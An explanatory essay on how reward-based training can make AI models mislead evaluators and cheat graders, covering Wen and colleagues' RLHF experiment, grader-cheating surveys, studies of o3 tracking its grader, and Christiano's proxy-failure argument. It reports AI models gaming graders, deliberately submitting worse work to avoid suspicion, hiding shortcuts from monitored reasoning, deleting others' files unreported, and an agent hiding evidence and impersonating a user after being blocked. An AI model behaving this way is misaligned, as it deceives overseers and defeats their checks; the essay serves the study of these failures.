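The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first trained the models to imitate good answers and then applied reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers.

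The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. They instead rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests in APPS, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

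The researchers then hired people to judge 250 items per task without telling them which version of the model produced each one. For the reading questions, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question and could see the passage. These judges earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. For the programs, they hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. A fully confident verdict earned the students $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, and less certain verdicts earned amounts in between.

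| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

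Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on items that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase reflects how the wrong answers were presented. By the cost formula given earlier, the rise in this rate from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent would raise the cost of each caught error by about 70 per cent.

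The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators got worse, depending on the case, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

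### How the wrong answers became persuasive

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked about the effects of redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about publishers' costs. After training, it gave what looked like quotations from economic studies, with figures for the gains to several countries. An evaluator accepted the answer, citing those figures. The trained model also argued more consistently. The earlier version sometimes revealed its error by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end.

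The programs changed in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. It also split its programs into fewer functions and used more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs now passed more often. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, and its clear layout made the fault easy to find.

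Wen and colleagues also trained models on the ground truth, rewarding them only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness went up, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. Evaluators became better at judging how much to trust the programs, and they more often said they were unsure on the reading questions, since the training hadn't rewarded persuasive arguments. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the damage.

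The study has limits. Its models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a more capable one might have produced more correct answers for training to reinforce, as in the easier half of the invented table. Evaluators with an hour per question would surely have caught more errors. But time pressure can't fully explain what the first reward model learned, because the people whose verdicts trained it had no time limit. The programming result is less direct than the other two, because that model never trained on human ratings. It learned to pass two simple tests, and its programs then fooled people who checked code much as those tests did.

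### When a program does the grading

The programming result combines two different failures. A model misleads a person when the person examines its work and comes away with a false belief about it. A model exploits an automatic grader when its work satisfies the grading program without doing the job. The people responsible may see this second problem as soon as they look, so it is easier to correct than the first. It may also be easier to learn, because the model trains directly against the grader's scores.

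There is now good evidence that AI models exploit automatic graders. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises in which success means finding a hidden piece of text. The average model passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but only 26.1 per cent of the time without cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files.

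Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The tracker's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, for example, had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

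These results show that a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily cheat all the time. It is still unclear from them why some models cheat less than others. A model may cheat less because its developer built better graders or trained specifically against cheating, or because the model is quicker to recognise a test.

### Models that track their grader

A model could cheat out of simple habit, like the robot hand that moved in front of the ball, or it could adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader will reward. A habit learned on one kind of task may not carry over to others, whereas a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards could affect almost anything the model does.

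Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that follows its developers. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed. They trained two copies of it, each on a large collection of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other's, the preferences were swapped.

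Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Before it saw any documents, the late version was already breaking its promise close to 87 per cent of the time.

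A similar pattern appeared in morally neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of the training run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on average over 14 coding tests, but results were mixed on two of the four tests that the researchers had used to validate the method.

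Evidence from other models supports the same conclusion. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success would earn points. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on coding tests and found an average shift of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave shifts of 15 and 2 points.

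Reinforcement learning may matter less in other model families. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to its initial training on text and later training on example answers. The researchers had not expected this, and they cautioned against applying it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The o3 finding came from intermediate versions that OpenAI never released. Both findings could be true if developers differ in how much reinforcement learning they use and in what they do before and after it.

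### Deliberate deception

A system deceives someone, in the ordinary sense, when it internally represents a claim as false and conveys it anyway so that the other party will believe it. The trained models in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have made persuasive errors without doing this. The researchers tested them with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the new models. This result would be expected if those models had no internal sign of intending to mislead, though they may have had one that the detector missed.

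The evidence of deception is stronger for more recent models. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 reasons that it will promise never to use the tool and then use it, and describes this as "explicit deception". They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These are single cases and don't show how common such behaviour is. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models in AISI's hacking tests would not admit to cheating when asked. A false denial is not necessarily deception, because a model may misdescribe its earlier behaviour without intending to mislead.

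Developers often look for intent in a model's written reasoning, which it produces before its final answer. Training can make that evidence less reliable too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the written reasoning affected the model's reward. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

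In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the other run. The explanation for the hand can apply here too. If mentioning a shortcut lowered the score, training would have favoured reasoning that left it out, whether or not the model meant to hide what it did.

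### Whether better graders solve the problem

One reply is that each case has a remedy. White lines let people see that the hand wasn't holding the ball. Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less when the reward was based on the ground truth. Even the late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. On this view, careless grading is the problem, and developers have good reason to fix it because models that cheat are annoying to use. Gray Swan's lowest rates suggest that some developers are succeeding.

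Better grading would improve the model's answers in the invented example of the contract questions. Suppose the developer teaches overseers to recognise nine-tenths of the convincing errors on the harder questions, perhaps using written critiques from another AI model, so that they approve these errors only 20 per cent of the time. With the same amount of training as before, 47 per cent of the model's answers are now correct instead of 26 per cent, and overseers approve 16 wrong answers per hundred instead of 46.

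The remaining tenth of the convincing errors still wins approval. If the developer trains harder, shifting the odds by a factor of 400 instead of 20, the share of correct answers rises to 80 per cent. But the false acceptance rate climbs back to 69 per cent, which means the remaining errors are as hard to catch as they were before the repair.

A developer also has to notice a fault before repairing it. The researchers could see that the hand was not holding the ball once they knew where to look. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually discover a bad reward by reading a few outputs themselves, which fails when the outputs are convincing, because developers can be fooled like anyone else. After repeated rounds of inspection and repair, the remaining faults will tend to be the ones that inspectors miss.

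Some remedies change how models cheat as well as how much. Kouremetis found that telling models not to cheat, in increasingly severe terms, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more when warned, and eight still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest wording. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the testing system.

The o3 results raise a further difficulty. A model that tracks its grader will behave well wherever it expects a good grader, so improving the grader improves the model's behaviour in training and in tests. The model may behave differently where it expects a worse grader or none, and good test results would not reveal this. Some models can also recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between grader and users as a test and submits the code that users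 would prefer.

Developers need a way to measure cheating that doesn't depend on the graders they are trying to improve. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni instead plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but a model may still find others that nobody planted.

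## Christiano's argument that measurable goals will displace the goals people want

Better graders can correct a model only if somebody eventually finds out the right answer. For many things people want, such as a well-informed public or a well-governed city, nobody can find that out in time to train a model on it. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) described what might happen if developers never solved this problem but deployed powerful AI anyway. They would train systems to pursue goals they could measure, and those goals would gradually displace the ones people cared about.

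Part I of Christiano's post describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe", which he contrasted with the familiar picture of a malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise. In this scenario, people do get richer for a while, experts disagree about whether things are going well, and there may be no moment when everyone recognises that something has gone wrong.

### The argument in five steps

Christiano told Part I as a story, but its reasoning comes down to five premises:

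1. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure over short periods. Other goals require an understanding of why an action will turn out well.
2. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning will widen the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies.
3. People will want to use this power for goals they cannot measure, so they will construct measurable proxies for them.
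4. As optimisation becomes more powerful, the proxies will come apart from the goals.
5. People will repair the proxies for a while, but the repairs will become too complex for human reasoning. They will then need trial and error of their own, which will also aim at something measurable.

Christiano concluded that "powerful optimization with easily-measurable goals" would eventually set society's course, in place of human intentions. The post illustrates the difference with five pairs of goals:

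| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

In Christiano's commercial example, profit stands in for the value that companies provide to consumers. He wrote that pursuing profit would eventually mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." In his policing example, the proxies are the number of complaints and how safe people say they feel. Police could improve both by preventing crime, but also by hiding their failures and intimidating people who might complain.

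Part I does not mention clicks, website visits or time spent using a product. Other people added those when they discussed it. Clarke's (2020) *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, for example, uses recommendation algorithms that maximise click-throughs. But Christiano had made the point directly some months before the post, in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said that if it is easy to train AI systems to make profits, attract visits to websites or get users to press a button saying the AI did well, the world will be increasingly optimised for those things rather than for good policies or for "helping us figure out what we want and how to get it". The interview also mentions time spent on websites. Neither the interview nor the post explains when a company would gain by choosing such a target, which is a question for economics.

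In Part I of the post, AI systems pursue the measurable targets that people gave them. Part II describes a different failure, in which training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. These systems score well because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. They behave as intended until a crisis gives them more to gain by stopping, and people may then lose control suddenly. The persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment fit Part I, since the models were doing what had won approval. Christiano expected the two failures to interact, and saw no clear distinction between a system whose target no longer matches what people want and a system that was never pursuing the target.

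### What trial and error can learn

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. Its staff can try many messages and keep the ones that work without knowing why. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on whether his vote would help create the kind of society he wants. No one can test this a thousand times and count the results. Christiano argued that people need to understand such a task even to know what to learn from new data about it.

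Better measurement can make some of these tasks learnable by trial and error. For example, a medical trial can follow patients for ten years and record who survives. But a system that gets one result per decade will learn much more slowly than one that gets a thousand an hour, so goals that take years to measure are still at a disadvantage.

Commenting on Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann objected that this is a limitation of current machine learning, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that favouring measurable goals was not "a general or necessary feature of AI". His argument was about a particular technology, which tries many things and does more of what works. John Maxwell, another commenter, asked why developers could not try many measurements and keep whichever generalised best. They could do so only if they had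 an independent way to tell which measurement still tracked the real goal, which again requires ground truth.

Critics have also asked why measurability deserves special attention when machine learning has other weaknesses, such as learning from little data and reasoning about cause and effect. One defender of the argument replied that further progress would probably remove all of these weaknesses, but that getting a system to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the most likely to go wrong. This claim is more modest than Christiano's and probably easier to defend now that people routinely give language models vague instructions and get sensible results.

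A larger search widens the gap between a proxy, such as how persuasive a campaign message is, and the goal, such as how much it informs voters. Suppose both qualities follow a normal distribution across messages, with a correlation of 0.3. On average, the most persuasive of 10 messages will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for persuasion and 0.46 above it for information. The most persuasive of 1,000 will be 3.24 above for persuasion and 0.97 above for information. The gap more than doubles, from 1.08 to 2.27, but voters are also better informed. A widening gap is therefore not enough for Christiano's argument, which also requires the proxy and the goal to move in opposite directions at some point.

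### Why people would settle for a proxy

People could refuse to hand over any task they cannot supervise. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can reject the design because they do not understand it, but if they always reject such proposals, they permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them. They can instead approve it and see whether the consequences are good, but then they are relying on whatever results they can observe, and those results become the proxy.

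Christiano thought that competition would push people towards approving. In the interview he called competitive pressure "in some sense, ... the only reason there's a problem". People whose property was completely secure could take AI slowly and carefully, but in practice those who go slowly fall behind those who don't. He added, however, that many people would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without rivals, because most people want nicer things next year, and that the problem might still be a third as large. On that rough guess, an agreement among rival developers would remove about two-thirds of the problem.

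Clarke gives an example from policing. American police departments use predictive algorithms that are biased against people of colour, and nobody knows how to train an algorithm for fairness itself. A department with crime targets and a limited budget does better on those targets by using a cheap algorithm than by hiring staff to think about bias. A chief who sees the problem may still keep the algorithm, because a rise in reported crime could damage their career.

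Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this example shows people getting something they would reject. If the alternative is more crime, higher costs and human bias in place of algorithmic bias, people might choose the algorithm even after careful thought. Clarke accepted the point but added that each such choice could make it harder to stop using these algorithms later, when the systems are more capable and a bad target does more harm.

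### When proxies and goals come apart

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* had described a simple example in 2016, a system that learned to play a boat-racing game. It was supposed to win races, but it was rewarded for picking up items along the way, so it collected those and did not complete the course properly. Anyone watching could see the fault. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to answer mathematically whether the same should happen with proxies in general.

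In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth explains and criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The model describes the state of the world by n features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility, u, depends on all n features, while the proxy depends on only k of them, where k is less than n. A cost function limits which states are feasible. They assume that utility, proxy and cost are all continuous and that each rises strictly with every feature it depends on, so increasing any feature moves the state closer to the cost limit.

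They then prove that if optimisation converges on a feasible state that maximises the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one of those features were any higher, lowering it would free some of the budget for a feature included in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is no more than 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. The table follows one possible route starting from x = 2 and y = 2.

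| Stage | x (the proxy) | y (not measured) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Using spare budget | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Budget exhausted | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Giving up some y | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Optimising the proxy helps while there is budget to spare. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and each further gain in x requires a larger loss in y. Between the third row and the last, the proxy rises by 6 per cent and true utility falls by 29 per cent. A developer who looked only at the proxy would see improvement all the way down the table. The quality of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries similarly rose and then fell as the models were trained harder against a reward model.

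The final state in this example is still slightly better than the starting point. If x and y both started at 3, true utility would fall from 6 to 4.25. The outcome also depends on how low y can go. If its lowest value were −10, true utility would end at about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers this dependence on lower limits. It uses a condition called compactness, which requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have at least that much true utility be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that a state cannot keep changing in one direction forever without either violating the cost constraint or falling below the chosen level. According to the theorem, compactness holds if and only if, for any proxy and any level of true utility, however low, the proxy omits some feature such that, if that feature's lower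 limit were low enough, optimisation would eventually bring true utility to that level or below and keep it there.

Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail. Compactness is too weak, because the harm follows only if the lower limits are low enough, which they may not be. It is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. For example, Neth puts x + y through an S-shaped function that never falls below zero. The best state is still where x and y are equal, and maximising x still leads away from it, but compactness no longer holds.

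Neth looks for a better explanation in the states where true utility is highest. If at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum in every such state, the first theorem already implies that maximising the proxy cannot lead to any of them. This condition is much easier to believe. The best possible newspaper, for example, presumably has more than the minimum amount of accuracy. But the argument shows only that the result falls short of the best, which is a much weaker conclusion than the catastrophe Christiano describes.

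Proxies do not always fail in this way. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y, so putting the whole budget into y maximises both. The same would be true of a product whose users came back only when it had helped them. The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends up and, as Neth points out, not how quickly it gets there. A developer can stop early, and the penalty for straying from the starting model encourages a training run to do so. However, stopping at the right moment requires some measurement of true utility, because the proxy does not show when true utility has peaked.

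The mathematics therefore supports part of Christiano's argument. Hard optimisation of an incomplete measure will sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out if the measured and unmeasured things compete for the same resources. The damage depends on how far the unmeasured things can fall, how much people value them and when the optimisation stops. These facts differ from case to case, and the theorems don't determine them.

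### Whether people can keep repairing the measures

In the two-feature example, adding y to the proxy would solve the problem. But if a proxy covers only 5 of 100 relevant features, adding one more still leaves out 94. Christiano expected people to make many such repairs successfully by recognising problems, improving the measures and banning particular abuses. Part I is pessimistic because he claimed that people will eventually be unable to keep making these repairs.

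Critics have replied that people have usually noticed when a new tool gives absurd answers. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, and later used it to plan a diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up on the algorithm and chose a diet by common sense. On this view, people apply a new method as widely as they can, find out where it fails and stop using it there. Computers made arithmetic much easier, but people did not stop valuing love or justice because a computer could not calculate them.

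Defenders of Christiano's argument have given two replies. One is that the argument concerns a future in which AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent of it, which has no precedent. The other is that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations. Dantzig could read the plan, see the vinegar and ignore it, whereas a deployed AI system acts on its own and its mistakes may be much harder to spot. The first reply weakens the critics' evidence but provides none for Christiano. The second is stronger because it explains why Dantzig's problem was easy to fix, which is that everybody knows 500 gallons of vinegar is a bad diet.

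Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's post, described how the repairs might go. An AI system in charge of traffic lights makes drivers go round in circles, because moving cars do not count as a traffic jam. Another system, rewarded for lower crime figures, makes the crime report forms longer. In each case the public complains and engineers fix the fault. Hobson thought that a series of such small scandals would slow deployment and keep the harm moderate, with AI systems no worse aligned than modern capitalism. But Hobson also noted that, after many patches, the crime system might find a method that people would not notice, in which case there would be no complaints to prompt a repair.

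People inside an institution can sometimes reveal such faults. Clarke discusses CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which influences officers' pay and promotion. Some officers under-reported crime to improve the figures. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. By the officers' account, crime still fell a great deal, so the statistics greatly exaggerated a real improvement. Clarke nevertheless thinks the pressure to improve the figures may have made cities less safe. The deception came to light because the people who manipulated the figures could talk about it, and Clarke worries that AI systems would be harder to question. Shah replied that researchers can examine an AI system more thoroughly than a human brain, so replacing individual workers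 with AI need not make an institution harder to understand.

Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, discussed when repairs might stop working. Christiano suggested that developers could prevent obvious disasters by training systems to act in ways that people would approve of on video. When things eventually went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to grasp. Shulman objected that a capable system might tamper with the camera instead, as Christiano had warned in earlier work. Christiano replied that most ways of doing this involve stages where the tampering is visible, which a weaker AI system could recognise and penalise. Christiano thought this defence would also break down, but only at a point that "seems quite late".

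AI could also help people judge better. Shah expected developers to solve Part I by default, since the argument assumes that human reasoning stays at today's level while AI systems improve. If AI assistance improves people's judgement as quickly as the systems they are judging improve, the repairs need not become too complex. Several researchers have tested whether it does.

### Whether the drift would be permanent

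People might notice that their society has drifted towards bad measures and try to correct this. Clarke proposed five obstacles that could stop them. Anyone who gives up AI while rivals keep it loses out to them. People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation. The official figures look good, so it is unclear whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems may resist correction, because it would lower the scores they optimize.

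Clarke found all five in history, though never all in one case. In the agricultural revolution, farming supported larger populations, which displaced hunter-gatherers even though individual farmers were arguably less healthy. After a few generations, the farmers had too many people to feed by hunting and had probably lost some of their hunting skills. In New Zealand, Māori tribes traded land for guns and tools because tribes with guns devastated those without them. The trade made them richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future, extended through broken agreements, confiscation and war.

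These cases make it plausible that a group can lose influence through a series of individually sensible choices. But the New Zealand case differs from Part I in an important way. The settlers had their own aims and used force when the Māori resisted, which makes them much more like the influence-seeking systems of Part II. The agricultural case involves no such opponent, but people in farming societies could still change their institutions.

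Christiano later drew a similar conclusion. In a clarification that a commenter quotes under the 2019 post, he described misaligned power-seeking as "the main way the problem is locked in". Part I can therefore explain how institutions come to serve the wrong goals, but explaining why people could never change them back also requires Part II. Shah likewise thought that dependence on the systems and resistance from them mattered more than Clarke's other three obstacles.

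It is also unclear how bad the resulting world would be. Clarke's possibilities range from slow human extinction to people living fairly worthwhile lives because repeated corrections made the proxies capture much of what they value. Clarke thought Christiano had in mind a world better than today's for the people living in it, but in which human values had little influence over the long-term future. People who care mainly about the next few decades might consider that a good outcome.

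### Would fairly good AI fix the problem?

Shulman's main objection was that the world in Part I is unstable. If developers had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and people would largely reverse harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users to maximise clicks. If people could no longer reverse those harms, they would soon lose control almost completely. Shulman therefore expected things to go either well or very badly, without a long period of drift.

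A commenter, SoerenMind, replied that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, as it might with any other task. SoerenMind argued that the plan would work if people could check the system's solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. SoerenMind conceded to Shulman that the process might continue as capabilities grew if each generation of AI could produce a better-aligned successor, but called that "a big assumption".

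Christiano's position in 2019 was closer to Shulman's than the post suggests. In the median outcome he expected, people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Part I described a likely form of failure in worlds where people had nearly succeeded and had already dealt with the most obvious dangers. Christiano also agreed that a takeover would follow soon after, perhaps within about a year, and that the post's closing image of humanity spreading through the stars in this condition was misleading.

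Current models offer a partial test of Shulman's argument, but people disagree about whether they are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes such favourable judgements by employees of AI companies. If evhub is right, the first half of Shulman's condition already holds, and developers should now be using these models to improve the next ones, but SoerenMind's question of who checks the improvements would remain.

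### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in the three 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto and in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published a few days later. By then he headed the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. He had also led the US government's AI Safety Institute.

The biggest change since 2019 was in timing. Field (2026) reported in *‘Sock puppets’* that Christiano told the audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover within that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026),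 in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if the world goes ahead as fast as it can.

These figures do not strictly contradict the 2019 forecast, in which catastrophe was already possible but less likely than not, but the emphasis is very different. Part I was about institutions drifting for years while people argued over whether anything was wrong. The 2026 warnings are mostly about AI systems that people could not compete with or control, which is the subject of Part II. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. That is broadly consistent with Christiano's 2019 comments, in which he expected the slow drift to be brief.

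Christiano still thinks the danger begins with how developers reward their systems. By Field's account, he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, called RLHF, which Christiano helped invent, a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards models for high scores and not for helping people. His example was a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and posed as a user of the product to argue that the request was reasonable. The agent was pursuing a task that people had set and could score, so the case resembles Part I more than Part II, even though it involved deception.

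According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In the lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is one reason the benefit might run out, because better grading may improve behaviour only where the model expects to be graded, as with o3.

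The 2019 post suggests a second reason. Christiano argued that any attempt to suppress influence-seeking behaviour depends on the overseer having some advantage over the system in knowledge or understanding. Developers can improve a grader only by recognising work that deserved a different score, and this becomes harder as the work gets further beyond their own abilities. In the lectures, Hinton compared supervising a more capable system to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. Both reasons explain why improvements to graders would stop working at some level of capability, but they do not establish that this will happen after a few generations. That is a forecast, and it depends partly on how much AI assistance can help the people doing the grading.

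Competition is central to Christiano's argument. He told the Toronto audience that developers who think somebody else will go ahead anyway could end up in a "race to the bottom", and that they should probably slow down now while they build the means to slow down later. Gibbs reported that Christiano meant "not training GPT-7" for the time being, rather than abandoning AI. In the interview, Christiano added that a developer who paused might have its systems stolen, which would make slowing down a much greater sacrifice.

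According to Patel, if developers do not slow down, the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors while AI progress is at its fastest. Shulman expected roughly this in 2019, and SoerenMind's objection still applies. People would have very little time to decide whether the proposed solution to a problem they had failed to solve themselves was right.

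## Why a company might choose the target it can measure

Christiano expected developers to train AI for profits, visits and approval, but did not explain when they would gain from doing so. A company that sells a chatbot can count return visits every day, but it can rarely find out whether the chatbot's advice helped anyone. Its managers presumably know that return visits are not the same as good advice, and users who get bad advice may leave. Whether the company still gains by pursuing return visits depends on how its staff divide their time, what its customers can find out, and where its money comes from.

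### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

To analyse how staff divide their time, economists usually use a model from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). The paper's first example is teachers' pay. A school can measure basic skills with a standardised test, but it has no good measure of curiosity or creative thinking. If it pays teachers by their students' test scores, they may spend more time on the tested skills and less on everything else. Critics of such schemes argued that a fixed salary would be better, and economists can use the model to work out when that is true.

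Suppose the team that trains a chatbot has 10 hours to improve it. An hour spent making its tone more agreeable raises the percentage of users who come back within a week (the return rate) by 1 point but adds nothing to user benefit. An hour spent on accuracy raises the return rate by 0.4 points and adds 1 unit of user benefit. These figures are invented, like those in the other chatbot examples below.

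| How the team spends its time | Gain in return rate | Gain in user benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours on tone | 10 points | 0 |
| 5 hours on each | 7 points | 5 |
| 10 hours on accuracy | 4 points | 10 |

If managers judge the team on the return rate, the team will spend all 10 hours on tone, because an hour on tone raises the rate more than an hour on accuracy does. Accuracy also raises the return rate, so managers who looked only at whether the two rise together might think they had chosen a good measure.

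The result is less extreme if tone becomes harder to improve. Suppose the first hour on tone adds 1 point and each later hour adds 0.1 less than the one before. After six hours, another hour on tone adds no more than an hour on accuracy. A team that then switches gains 6.1 points and gives users 4 units of benefit, less than half of what was possible.

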